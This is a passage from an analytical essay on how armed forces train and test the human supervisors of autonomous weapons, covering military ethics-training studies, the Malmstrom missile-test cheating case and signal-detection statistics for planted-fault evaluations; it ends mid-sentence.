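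Putting artificial targets into a live weapon system would be much more dangerous than putting a picture of a gun into an X-ray image of a suitcase. At level 5, a supervisor might approve an attack on a target that doesn't exist, so the software would have to block the shot. At level 6, a fault in that block could be fatal even if the supervisor did nothing. Supervisors might also dismiss a strange but real track as another test. During an actual attack, even a few seconds spent on an artificial target could lead to deaths.

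In a safer version, supervisors would practise on a separate console for ten minutes before each watch. They would judge recorded or simulated recommendations, about half of them wrong, and learn the answer after each one. The recommendations could come at the speed of real engagements. Nobody has shown that the effect of such a warm-up would last through a 12-hour watch, so an armed force would have to test how often to repeat it, perhaps at every change of crew. It would also have to check for false alarms, because practice that makes supervisors quicker to suspect an error could lead them to stop a correct shot at an incoming missile.

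Planted errors need a clear right answer, or supervisors will learn the instructor's opinion from the feedback. A supervisor who misses an ambulance parked beside a launcher can learn from that mistake. Whether the launcher was important enough to justify endangering the ambulance crew should be discussed rather than marked right or wrong.

The airport method would suit intelligence analysts better than missile crews. An analyst checking a ship's cargo usually has more than a few seconds, can compare the AI's summary with the manifest, and doesn't control a weapon. Supervisors could occasionally put a false summary into the analyst's queue and withdraw it before it reached anyone else. This would give the analyst regular practice at catching the kind of mistake that sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship.

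## Training soldiers in ethical decisions: programmes and results

Armed forces have tried several ways to teach soldiers to make ethical decisions, but it has been harder to find out whether the teaching worked. They have used short discussions led by officers, week-long courses, staged incidents in field exercises and, most recently, software for commanders who will use autonomous weapons.

These programmes have produced four kinds of evidence: opinions (what trainees think of a course or say they would do), reasoning (how well they analyse a dilemma, usually on paper), reported conduct (what they say they have done) and observed conduct (what somebody else saw them do). Conduct is what matters to civilians, but hardly any studies have measured it directly.

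### Ninety minutes of ethics in Iraq

In 2006 the US Army added questions about ethics to its mental-health survey of soldiers in Iraq. Only 44 per cent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, and 13 per cent said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily. The answers were much the same in 2007, so the general commanding a division in Iraq ordered ethics training for all its soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed the results in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

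The division's psychiatrist developed the training with legal, medical and personnel officers and a chaplain. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training had reached everyone. Soldiers had complained about slide presentations, so the leaders showed short clips from feature films and started discussions with scripted questions.

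A clip from *Platoon* shows soldiers searching a village just after a fight. Leaders used it to discuss stress, excessive force and the warning signs that a unit is losing control, such as cursing at people or killing animals. They used a clip from *Black Hawk Down* to discuss how to tell whether a child is a combatant. Leaders could connect each discussion to what their own unit was facing that week.

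The researchers compared two anonymous surveys. In August 2007, before the training, 397 randomly selected soldiers from the brigade answered the first. About three months after the training, the researchers invited another 500 soldiers to take the second, and 421 did.

| Soldiers who said that they... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
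| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| had met ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

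All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking, which could be due to chance. Soldiers' opinions and self-reported conduct were better after the training, although nobody independently observed their behaviour. More than a third still did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

The share of soldiers who had stopped a comrade from mistreating someone fell from 5.0 per cent in the first survey to 2.9 per cent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Soldiers also had less mistreatment to stop. The number who had seen any fell from 34 to 12, while the number who had stopped some fell from 20 to 12. The questions about seeing and stopping mistreatment were separate, so the answers may not describe the same incidents.

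The main weakness is that the study had no untrained brigade for comparison. Warner and colleagues reply that the improvement is all the more notable because the Army's earlier survey found that conduct tended to worsen with time in Iraq. That is a fair point, but their figures suggest another explanation. Exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. The combat questions covered the whole deployment, which had lasted three or four months at the first survey and about 11 at the second. Yet 50 per cent of the first group had been attacked or ambushed, and 51 per cent of the second. Warner and colleagues treat this as a sign that the groups were comparable. It could equally mean that the later months were quieter, in which case misconduct might have fallen without any training.

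The soldiers may also have been less candid in the second survey. Both surveys were anonymous, but by the second one every soldier had heard from their own leaders what conduct the Army expected. Some soldiers may also have answered carelessly, ticking the same box for every statement. More than half agreed with each of nine statements about the training, including that it used good examples and that it gave the impression all soldiers were committing violations.

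Warner and colleagues credit the improvement to the discussions with leaders rather than the choice of films. A drone unit could easily copy these discussions. For example, a commander could tell the whole crew what will happen to a supervisor who stops an attack in good faith and turns out to be wrong. It is less clear from the Iraq results whether supervisors would then make better decisions, because the survey covered the conduct of people who met civilians face to face. Supervisors at a console cannot kick a civilian, and are more likely to do wrong by failing to look closely at the person on the screen.

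### Ethical problems in field exercises

Soldiers who discuss a film clip are usually rested and safe. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, argue that they should also practise ethical decisions while tired and under pressure. Stress narrows people's attention, and loss of sleep can make them worse at recognising a moral issue. Messervey, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking*, similarly object that military ethics training has concentrated on careful reasoning in classrooms, although extreme conditions on operations can produce quite different thinking.

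Canada had already tried this with troops bound for Afghanistan, who ended their preparation with a three-week live exercise called Exercise Maple Guardian. The organisers staged ethical incidents while the troops were patrolling or mentoring Afghan police, without stopping the exercise. A patrol might come across a woman being beaten, or hear that members of the Afghan security forces were stealing or committing sexual abuse.

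The exercise controllers then followed what happened at every level of command. If a patrol reported the beating to its platoon commander, but the commander was busy with a simulated attack and didn't pass the report on, the controllers could stage the incident again, introduce a different one, or stop the action and talk to the leaders about how they should have reacted. They also explained the lesson to the soldiers involved and discussed it in the formal debriefing. This tested the unit as well as the individual, since a soldier may do the right thing to no effect if nobody further up responds.

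Thompson and Jetly want designers to draw such incidents from the experience of recent veterans, and to include some that have no good solution. They want people with operational experience to lead the discussion afterwards. They also warn that the training could leave some soldiers more vulnerable at first, because noticing more moral problems gives them more to be troubled by. Soldiers who object to their comrades' actions may face bullying, so the exercises should deal with that as well.

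Maple Guardian shows that an army can observe ethical conduct in an exercise. The Canadian controllers watched it directly, which the researchers in Iraq could not do. But Thompson and Jetly give no figures on how often units responded properly or whether they improved, so it is unclear whether the exercise changed their conduct.

A Norwegian experiment published in 2001 illustrates what such observation can uncover. Instructors ordered 44 military cadets, who had gone almost a week without sleep on a combat course, to attack a small camp with live ammunition. The instructors had said the figures in the camp were realistic dummies, but they were living people, who began to move about in plain view before the order to fire came. The instructors had secretly made the weapons harmless.

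Twenty-six cadets tried to fire. Fifteen of them said later that they had seen nothing unusual, while 11 had noticed something odd, such as people moving, and pulled the trigger anyway. Of the 18 who held their fire, 16 had realised that the people were alive, but only one tried to warn the others.

The researchers had no rested group for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to exhaustion. But it does distinguish between failures that an essay or a survey would probably have missed. In James Rest's four-component model, the 15 cadets who noticed nothing failed in sensitivity. The silent ones had the sensitivity and made the right choice for themselves, but didn't act to stop anybody else. Surveys of Canadian troops in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010 gave much more reassuring results. Across five task forces, 85 to 97 per cent of respondents said they might or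 would intervene if Canadian soldiers were mistreating non-combatants. The situations and the people were different, but the contrast is a good reason not to use stated intentions to predict what exhausted people will do.

An air-defence or drone unit could run a similar exercise at the console. In the twentieth hour of a watch, civilians might enter an area where two supervisors each have a weapon about to attack. Instructors would observe whether each supervisor noticed the civilians and stopped the weapon, and whether either told the other.

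### A week of dilemmas in Switzerland

The best-designed study of ethical reasoning comes from the Swiss armed forces. In 2011 Seiler and colleagues reported a quasi-experiment, which compared a trained group with an untrained one without assigning officers to them at random. Forty-six officers took a five-day course with six hours of teaching a day. The comparison group was 86 captains and majors on staff courses, who were about three years older on average.

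The course combined some theory with six dilemmas from the experience of Swiss personnel on missions. The officers worked through each dilemma in five stages, illustrated here with an invented case. A surveillance drone has found a wounded enemy soldier, and the only medical team nearby is waiting for casualties from the officers' own side.

1. The trainers present the case.
2. Each officer works out a solution alone, guided by a fixed set of questions.
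3. The officers compare their solutions in small groups. One might point out that the drone could stay overhead and guide a rescue later, which nobody else had considered.
4. Each group has to agree on a single best solution.
5. The groups present their solutions to one another.

The fourth stage probably produces much of the training's effect, because officers who must reach agreement have to find out why they disagree. If they were free to disagree, they wouldn't have to explain much.

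On the first and last days, the officers wrote short essays on two dilemmas. Independent raters judged what the officers had considered, such as the moral issues and ways to make up for any harm they caused. They also judged the officers' method, including how well they analysed the situation and justified their decision. Both improved significantly over the week. Before the course, even these experienced officers had approached moral problems with little structure, although they presumably had plenty of practice in structured military planning.

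Six months later, 20 of the officers, fewer than half of those trained, took another test. They scored lower than at the end of the course but higher than at the start. The lasting gains were in noticing the moral and practical issues and in the method of reaching a decision. This is encouraging for supervisors, who may go months without facing a serious dilemma, but the officers who came back may have been the ones who cared most about the subject.

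The Swiss study found a change in the officers' reasoning but did not test their conduct. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to write a good answer, because the raters were looking for the kind of structure the course had taught. The officers also wrote their essays with no attack about to begin, which is fairly similar to writing a limit for a drone the day before a mission but not to vetoing an attack within 20 seconds.

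Other programmes have weaker evidence. *Advancing ethics support in military organizations* describes a tool to help military employees reflect on their own and other people's values. The paper concludes that the tool is promising, based on five interviews, notes from 45 meetings with trainers and comments from 755 participants. This evidence consists of opinions, though from an unusually large number of people.

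Ethical attitudes can also get worse during training. The US Marine Corps combines martial-arts instruction with guided discussions of ethics. Siedlik and colleagues surveyed 55 newly enlisted Marines three times over six weeks of training that included this programme. The recruits became more likely to say they would act unethically and to approve of others doing so. The study had no comparison group, so the martial-arts programme may not have caused the change. Still, an armed force that only counts how many people complete its ethics training would not notice such a decline.

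### Leadership in Moral Awareness

The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research (WRAIR) developed the US Army's Leadership in Moral Awareness (LIMA) training for a different purpose, to have leaders reduce moral injury among their soldiers. WRAIR's *LIMA 2-Hour Training Curriculum* (2025) introduces leaders to moral injury and ways to prevent it. In the accompanying slides, WRAIR (2025) defines moral awareness as the ability to recognise and consider the moral side of volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous situations. The course teaches leaders to set clear expectations, connect the Army's values to moral awareness, and encourage forgiveness.

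Gonzalez (2025), in *WRAIR develops Leadership in Moral Awareness training to protect against moral injury*, reports that chaplains piloted the training with units at two Army bases. In an evaluation with 26 soldiers, more than 95 per cent (at least 25 soldiers) considered the training important, clear and beneficial. This is a good result for an early version of a course, but it shows only that the soldiers approved of it. It does not show whether their leaders behaved differently afterwards or whether anyone made better decisions.

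An earlier study, *Leadership in moral awareness* (2024), surveyed 177 National Guard soldiers after a deployment but did not test the training. It tested a questionnaire about leaders' behaviour and examined whether that behaviour affected the link between combat and mental-health symptoms.

The course could still be useful to a drone unit, because supervisors may also suffer moral injury and need help recovering. But recovering from one wrongful attack might not make a supervisor better at noticing the next, so the unit would need other training for that.

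### West Point's software for commanders of autonomous weapons

West Point's TEELAWS project (Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems) began in August 2024, when Boston Graf, a cadet who led the project, started reviewing what it means for a commander to use these weapons responsibly, ethically and legally. The cadets wanted to know what would enable a commander to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 requires. They then developed training software with the company Perceptronics Solutions. The academy was testing the software in its course on philosophy and ethical reasoning in April 2026, according to *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article from West Point's public affairs office (Bartelt, 2026).

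The software follows what the cadets call a theory of moral agency, which has four aspects:

- Understanding means knowing what the weapon can and can't do, along with the relevant facts of the situation.
- Appreciation is the aspect that Bartelt's article leaves unexplained. Doctors use the same four terms when they assess whether a patient can consent to treatment, and for them it means grasping that the facts apply to one's own case. A commander might know that a weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, for instance, but fail to appreciate that it is harvest time.
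- Choice means deciding how to use the weapon. Trainees practise this in tactical decision games, short exercises in which they must choose a course of action with the forces and information they have.
- Reasoning comes afterwards, when trainees reflect on their choice with the help of coaching.

During a game, trainees fill in what the cadets call a "tension table". They divide the mission into subtasks and decide whether the weapon, a soldier or the commander will do each one. They then check whether the weapon can do the tasks they have given it. The table shows trainees what they are delegating. Someone who says "the robot will cover the road" may not have noticed that this involves at least three jobs and that the robot is good at only one.

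### An ambush, step by step

Bartelt gives an ambush as an example of a decision that trainees divide into subtasks. The details that follow, including all the numbers, are illustrative, but they are in the order of the four aspects.

A lieutenant's platoon has to ambush enemy supply trucks on a forest road at dusk. It has three squads and an armed ground robot with a thermal camera. The software first explains the robot's strengths and limits. The robot can detect a vehicle from two kilometres away and never gets tired. But it often confuses the enemy's trucks with those of local timber companies, which use the same model, and it can't recognise a surrender.

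The lieutenant now has to appreciate what this means here. The road runs past a sawmill, and intelligence suggests that about half of the trucks at dusk are civilian. The lieutenant makes a first plan, then revises it after coaching:

| Subtask | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and report vehicles | Robot | Robot |
| Decide whether a truck is military | Robot | Robot, then a soldier with binoculars |
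| Give the order to fire | Robot | Lieutenant |
| Stop the lead truck | Robot | Robot, after the order |
| Stop the attack if someone surrenders | Nobody | Squad leader with a control that halts the robot |
| Treat the wounded and guard prisoners | Squad | Squad |

The most serious mistake in the first plan is the row marked "Nobody". The lieutenant had never thought of accepting surrenders as a separate task, so the omission was not deliberate.

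The software also scores each course of action with a Bayesian model, which starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it as evidence arrives. Bartelt reports that the score represents the degree of confidence that an action complies with the law of armed conflict. The real model covers several legal principles, but a simplified version could cover only distinction and estimate how likely it is that a truck the platoon attacks is military.

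Suppose there are 50 military and 50 civilian trucks on this road, and the robot labels 90 per cent of the military trucks and 20 per cent of the civilian trucks as military. It will then label 45 military trucks and 10 civilian trucks as military. Under the first plan, a truck that the robot attacks therefore has a 45 in 55 chance of being military, or about 82 per cent.

In the revised plan, a soldier checks each truck that the robot has picked out. Suppose the soldier confirms 95 per cent of the military trucks and mistakenly confirms 5 per cent of the civilian ones. That leaves about 42.8 military trucks and 0.5 civilian trucks, so the military share rises to about 99 per cent. This assumes that the soldier and the robot make their mistakes independently. If fog hides the sawmill's markings from both of them, the soldier will catch far fewer of the robot's mistakes.

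The software also runs a sensitivity analysis to identify the factors that most influence the score. In this example, halving the robot's rate of false labels would raise the score from 82 to 90 per cent, and moving to a road where only one truck in five is civilian would raise it to 95 per cent. Adding the soldier has the largest effect, so the coaching might include asking the lieutenant who else could identify the trucks. That question is a better prompt than a mark out of 100 because it directs the lieutenant to something in the plan that they can change.

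Even a perfect version of this calculation would not show whether an attack was lawful, because the legal standard is based on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have acted lawfully even if the truck turns out to be carrying timber.

### What the score leaves out

The biggest problem with calling this an "ethical score" is that it estimates legal compliance, which is only part of ethics. Suppose the trucks are certainly military, but the drivers have stopped to eat and left their rifles in the cabs, and the platoon could probably capture them. A thoughtful lieutenant might still hesitate to attack, even though an attack might score close to 100 per cent. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, reads the directive's call for human judgement as resting on established ethical traditions, which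 include duty and virtue as well as rules for fighting. If that is right, the score covers only some of what American policy requires of a commander.

Trainees may also learn to aim for a high score from the model. After a few games, a cadet will have noticed that adding a human observer raises the score, and may add one to every plan without asking whether the observer can see the road. The Swiss essays had a milder form of this problem. People aim for the mark in any marked exercise, but a precise number makes it easier for them to believe they have finished the ethical work.

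Someone also has to decide what score is good enough. *Supporting Ethical Decision-Making for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2024) describes what appears to be the model behind TEELAWS. People set its ethical preferences and thresholds in accordance with the laws of war and tactical needs. At 82 per cent, about 18 of every 100 trucks attacked would be civilian. The law of armed conflict doesn't specify a percentage, so choosing one is a moral decision. Trainees would learn more from debating the threshold than from being told whether they had passed it.

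The designers answer that the score is meant to start a conversation. The coaching is based on the sensitivity analysis, and an instructor then discusses the decision with the class. Major Grace Ryan, who advised the cadets, says the coaching tool helped classes discuss how their considerations fitted the mission and their tolerance for risk, and whether the weapon could do the task they had given it. Graf considers the reflection and discussion the powerful part. One of the cadets' examples is whether to have an autonomous weapon call for artillery fire in an area with both enemy fighters and civilians. That decision requires an understanding of the context that a single number can't provide.

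This is a good answer for a philosophy class at West Point, where the instructor can ask about the drivers eating their dinner. It is less convincing for the basic course that every new Army officer takes, where Graf hopes for wider use. Busy instructors there may have little training in ethics, and the score will be the easiest part of the exercise to record. Instructors could reduce the danger by hiding the score until trainees have written down their decision and their reasons. They could also include games in which the score is plainly misleading, for instance when the model has no information about a funeral procession behind the trucks.

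The model appears to have come from a 2021 Air Force project to help operators judge how far they could trust a lethal robot's ethical behaviour, as described by Inknowvation (2021), a site that lists research awards. The 2024 article argues that people will need AI support to make prompt ethical decisions in real time. It proposes using the model in war games and training, and possibly later in real operations, where it would recommend whether to strike. Officers who had spent a course learning to raise the model's score might then find its recommendations hard to overrule. Even without such training, most of the volunteers in Holbrook's experiments gave way to a robot whose advice was random.

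The cadets also argue that the ethical decision is usually the best tactical decision. This may well be true, and it is a sensible way to interest future infantry officers in the subject. But soldiers need little moral strength to do the right thing when it also helps them win. The games most worth playing are those in which ethics and tactics conflict, such as letting the trucks pass because the soldier with the binoculars isn't sure, knowing that the ammunition will reach the enemy by morning.

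TEELAWS has not yet reported any results for trainees. The 2024 article describes successful initial trials of the model and its interface, but does not show that people who use them make better decisions. The only evidence from West Point so far is the favourable opinion of those who built the software and taught with it. Measuring the software's effect there would require a comparison group, because cadets' attitudes change anyway. Bell surveyed more than 1,000 cadets and civilian students and found that West Point cadets gave more weight to protecting civilians in their final year than in their first, while students at civilian universities showed no such change.

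### Supervisors themselves

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of ethics training with people who supervise autonomous weapons. New proposals still focus on scoring decisions. A November 2025 conference paper, whose abstract appears in In Compliance Magazine, offers a mathematical model of ethical decisions for fighter pilots working with AI, partly for use in combat training, but it is not a trial of such training.

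Devitt proposed in 2023 that armed forces assess the commanders of autonomous systems in training and in reviews after real operations, and left each country to decide how much training to require. Such reviews could provide evidence of observed conduct, which nearly all the programmes so far lack. Researchers in Iraq had to ask soldiers whether they had mistreated anyone, whereas a console can record what was on the screen, when the supervisor looked more closely and when they stopped the weapon. A drone unit could compare its records from before and after a course if its supervisors had met enough difficult cases.

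## What an evaluation of supervisors would have to measure

A console can record everything a supervisor does, but if the machine seldom fails, the record will contain few of the machine's mistakes. An armed force that wants to know whether its supervisors can catch those mistakes has to introduce some itself and decide beforehand what counts as good performance. Most training records instead cover who attended, whether they liked the course and how they did on a written test. People can attend a course without learning from it, and they may enjoy it even if it teaches them bad habits. A written test can show that a supervisor knows a drone confuses tractors with tanks, but it can't show whether the supervisor would notice the drone making that mistake.

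Certified people can be much less able than their certificates suggest. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes tests of inspectors who look for hidden flaws in equipment without cutting it open. When experienced, certified inspectors first attempted a test that simulated real inspections, usually no more than half passed. Some of the flawed test pieces came from equipment that had been in service, which is evidence that the test was realistic.

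### The missile officers at Malmstrom

American nuclear missile officers have a job much like a weapon supervisor's. They spend 24 hours at a time in a launch control centre, looking after missiles they expect never to fire. In 2013 Air Force agents investigating drug use found that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had answers to a monthly proficiency test on their phones.

At the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said an investigation had substantiated 79 of the 88 cheating cases it reviewed. Some of the officers involved had shared or requested answers, and others had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The cheating may have begun as early as November 2011.

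Each officer took three tests a month, of about 30 questions each. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers felt they had to score 100, and in some cases test scores alone decided who got promoted. Wilson said none of the officers needed the answers to pass. The Air Force retested the whole missile force in January 2014, and Air Force Global Strike Command reported that 97 of the first 100 officers passed. This fits Wilson's account, although the 34 officers then under suspicion were already off crew duty and may not have been among the 100.

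*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) explains why commanders relied so heavily on the scores. Nothing visible happened when a shift went well, so commanders could tell officers apart only when somebody made a mistake. A commander of drone supervisors would have the same difficulty, and more reliable drones would make it more tempting to use test scores instead.

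The tests damaged the training they were supposed to check. According to Fujii-Takamoto's summary of the Air Force's investigation, officers came to believe that admitting their errors was counterproductive. Simulator sessions had turned into evaluations, which left officers few chances to learn from mistakes. The monthly programme also discouraged deputies from asking questions. Officers considered the tests irrelevant to their proficiency, and had to take them alone although they worked in crews. Some were used to helping crewmates and did so during the tests too.

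Outside inspectors didn't expose the cheating. In October 2013, while it was apparently still going on, Malmstrom's commander announced that the unit had received a "perfect score" in an inspection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The unit had failed its previous inspection two months earlier.

The tests were only one cause of the scandal. The other two missile bases had a similar testing culture, and investigators found no cheating there, though reporters at the briefing doubted that the investigators had looked as hard. Wilson thought the scandal would probably not have happened without a few particular officers. Fujii-Takamoto blames decades of neglect after the Cold War. But an armed force can change its tests more quickly than it can undo decades of neglect, and the pressure for perfect scores gave ordinary officers a reason to join in.

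The Air Force responded by recording only whether officers passed. It planned to evaluate them about every 17 months through written tests, a simulator session and observation during a real shift. A reporter asked how anyone could evaluate them in the field when they can't launch a missile. Wilson replied that crews make many other decisions there, and that the simulator would cover emergencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure* reports that new officers would have time to master the system before being held to the same standard as experienced ones.

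Recording only a pass removes the reward for perfection, but it also discards the scores that would show a slow decline in skill. For weapon supervisors, it would be better to give detailed scores to trainers and researchers and tell commanders only who is qualified.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A supervisor who stopped everything the machine did would catch every fault but be useless, so an evaluation has to mix faulty actions with correct ones and count how often the supervisor stops or allows each kind.

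| | The machine is wrong | The machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stops it | Caught fault | Wrongful stop |
| Supervisor lets it act | Missed fault | Correct action allowed |

A supervisor's detection rate is the share of faulty actions they stop, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions they stop. Suppose supervisor A stops 90 per cent of faulty actions and 40 per cent of correct ones, while supervisor B stops 80 per cent of faulty actions and 5 per cent of correct ones. Counting only missed faults would make A look better.

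Signal detection theory offers a way to compare them. It assumes that each case gives the supervisor a certain amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct actions look odd and some faulty ones look normal. The supervisor stops the machine when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well the supervisor separates the two groups:

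d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64.

- Supervisor A: z(90%) − z(40%) = 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5
- Supervisor B: z(80%) − z(5%) = 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5

B is much better at telling faults from correct actions, and A catches more faults only because A stops the machine far more readily. The theory predicts that B would catch about 99 per cent of faults if B were as quick to stop the machine as A, and that A would catch only about 46 per cent if A were as cautious as B.

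Supervisor B may only need to be told to speak up sooner, whereas supervisor A has to learn what a fault looks like. A change to the console could also affect either sensitivity or the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes this distinction for language models that check recommendations. A longer explanation of how a recommendation was reached might make errors harder to recognise, or it might make the checker more inclined to reject all recommendations, including correct ones. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught could mistake the second effect for an improvement.

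Sensitivity alone isn't enough. A supervisor with a d′ of 2.5 could be so reluctant to intervene that they caught only 20 per cent of faults, while wrongly stopping fewer than one in 2,000 correct actions. The report on each supervisor should therefore give both rates as well as d′. The armed force must decide which mistake matters more. Wrongly stopping an attack on a parked truck may delay it by ten minutes, but wrongly stopping an interceptor may let a missile through.

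A supervisor can also score poorly because the system is badly designed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that monitoring gets worse when the system hides the relevant clues, shows them late or scatters them across several displays. Before blaming a supervisor for missing a fault, evaluators should check whether experts can find it using the same displays in the same amount of time.

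### When faults are rare

Good rates in a test can produce surprising results at work. Suppose the machine makes one fault in every 1,000 actions, and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 100,000 actions:

1. There are 100 faults, and the supervisor catches 90.
2. There are 99,900 correct actions, and the supervisor wrongly stops 4,995.
3. Of 5,085 stops, only 90 are justified, which is under 2 per cent.

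A commander looking at those stops might judge the supervisor incompetent and order them to intervene less, even though the supervisor prevents nine in ten serious errors. For half of the stops to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. To demonstrate a rate that low, the supervisor would have to oversee about 3,300 correct actions without wrongly stopping any of them.

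It is more practical to treat each stop as a pause while somebody checks another sensor. If that check confirms 95 per cent of the real faults and clears 99 per cent of the correct actions, about 86 faults and 50 correct actions remain stopped. Then 63 per cent of the final refusals are justified, provided that the second sensor's errors are independent of the first's. An evaluation should count pauses separately from refusals, so that supervisors don't lose marks for pausing to make a sensible check.

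The rarity of real faults also limits what a short test can predict. Evaluators have to plant many faults to get enough cases, but the studies of X-ray screening found that people report faults more readily when they see them often. A test in which a fifth of the cases are faulty may measure sensitivity fairly well but still overestimate how many faults the supervisor would stop on an ordinary watch. Evaluators therefore need to introduce some faults without warning, hours into an uneventful simulated watch.

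### How many cases a test needs

If a supervisor catches 20 planted faults out of 20, we can conclude with the usual 95 per cent confidence only that they catch at least about 86 per cent of faults in the long run. Someone who catches 86 per cent would still catch 20 in a row about one time in 20, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. The table gives the number of faults needed to support other detection rates.

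| Detection rate to support | Faults needed if the supervisor misses none | Faults needed if the supervisor misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If faults occur once per 1,000 actions, a supervisor would have to oversee about 59,000 real actions to encounter 59 faults, so planting faults is the only realistic way to test an individual.

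NASA faces the same problem with inspectors who look for flaws in spacecraft parts. It requires inspections of critical metal parts to have a 90 per cent probability of detecting a flaw of a given size, with 95 per cent confidence. According to other NASA guidance, one of its standard methods for demonstrating this uses 29 flawed specimens, the same number as in the table.

NASA requires such a test only for cases outside its standard flaw sizes, and inspectors who take it must repeat it periodically. For some common inspection methods, NASA sets these sizes large enough that most certified inspectors should find the flaws. Prosser (2023), in a NASA briefing, says the sizes are based partly on a large trial in the early 1970s with inspectors from several companies.

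An armed force could similarly test a sample of supervisors on obvious faults, such as a target far outside the permitted area, and test everyone on subtle ones. It would have to run the large trial first, because EPRI's results suggest that certified people often do worse than their certificates imply.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good supervisors. Someone who catches 95 per cent of faults on average would catch all 29 in a 29-fault test only about 23 per cent of the time. If failing ended careers, the test would create the same pressure for perfection as the one at Malmstrom. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer and more informative.

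All these figures are valid only if each fault is a separate test of the supervisor. Twenty false tracks caused by the same interference are closer to one test repeated 20 times, since anyone who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. A supervisor might also be excellent at spotting false tracks but poor at noticing an out-of-date map, so an armed force that needs a guarantee for each kind of fault has to test enough cases of each.

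Comparing two supervisors also requires a fairly large test. If each judged 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, the difference in d′ between A and B would be too large to attribute to chance, but with only 20 of each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### The conditions of the test

Supervisors may do well in a quiet classroom and badly on watch, so they should take the test under the conditions where they would have to catch a real fault. If their console has a tool that warns of suspicious targets, they need to judge some cases with it and some without. The retest should come after months of ordinary work, just before a scheduled refresher, because a test on the last day of a course measures the skill at its peak.

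Time limits matter because a correct decision can come too late. If the supervisor has 30 seconds to veto an attack, a veto after 35 seconds counts as a miss, but evaluators should record it separately from a fault that the supervisor never noticed. In their decision course for Patriot crews, Graves and colleagues scored the quality of decisions and ignored speed. That is sensible for people who are still learning, but a test that decides who can go on duty should also score speed.

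The cases must also be new to the person taking the test. People outside the unit should write them, and some should involve causes that the course never mentioned, such as a colleague entering the wrong coordinates. Otherwise the test measures only routine expertise. If an organisation reuses cases, people will also quickly share the answers by phone, as they did in the Air Force.

Testing individuals isn't enough if they work in crews. A crew can fail to act on a fault that one member noticed, because that person said nothing or because the others were too busy to listen. Evaluators should compare what each person noticed with what the crew did. They should also have crews hand over control in the middle of an exercise, since the incoming supervisor may never be told about a doubtful sensor. A crew's score applies only to that group, so the unit has to repeat the exercise when key members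 change.

Drzymala and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the military still didn't fully understand how to evaluate supervisory control. Patriot crews already had standards for separate tasks, but such standards aren't enough to evaluate supervisory control.

### Following supervisors over time

A single test can't show whether automation is eroding a supervisor's skill. Gan and Gan modelled how skill declines when an automated checker takes over the work, and they propose a way to measure that decline. The organisation first specifies which errors people must catch, how quickly, and what information they would have if the checker failed. It then plants such errors among cases that independent experts have verified, and tests people with and without the checker.

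In their model, the squares of d′ add up when a person and a checker contribute independent evidence. Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 1.5 alone, and the warning tool has a d′ of 2.0 on the same cases. Together they should reach the square root of 1.5² + 2.0², which is 2.5. If the supervisor scores only 2.0 with the tool on, the two together are no better than the tool alone. The supervisor may be deferring to the tool, or both may be using the same clues. The comparison works best if the tool gives a graded score, because a yes or no discards part of its evidence.

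Evaluators can use the same tests to detect whether the tool has got worse without anyone noticing. They would run it alone on new cases from current operations every few months. If its d′ fell, the enemy might have found a better decoy, or the drones might have moved to terrain the tool was never built for.

To measure how fast skill fades, the organisation would repeat the unaided test and compare each result with the previous one, accounting for the person's practice and training in between. It would have to record actual practice rather than hours at a console.

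Chance variation is a serious obstacle. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases would measure d′ in their main example with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too imprecise to detect the loss they assume over a single period. Adding 300 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra cases help so much because a good supervisor wrongly stops very few correct actions, so a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Evaluators would also need to combine results from many people or wait longer between tests.

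Gan and Gan's larger proposal is an experiment in which every team eventually gets the checker, but in a random order. With 12 drone crews, it might run as follows:

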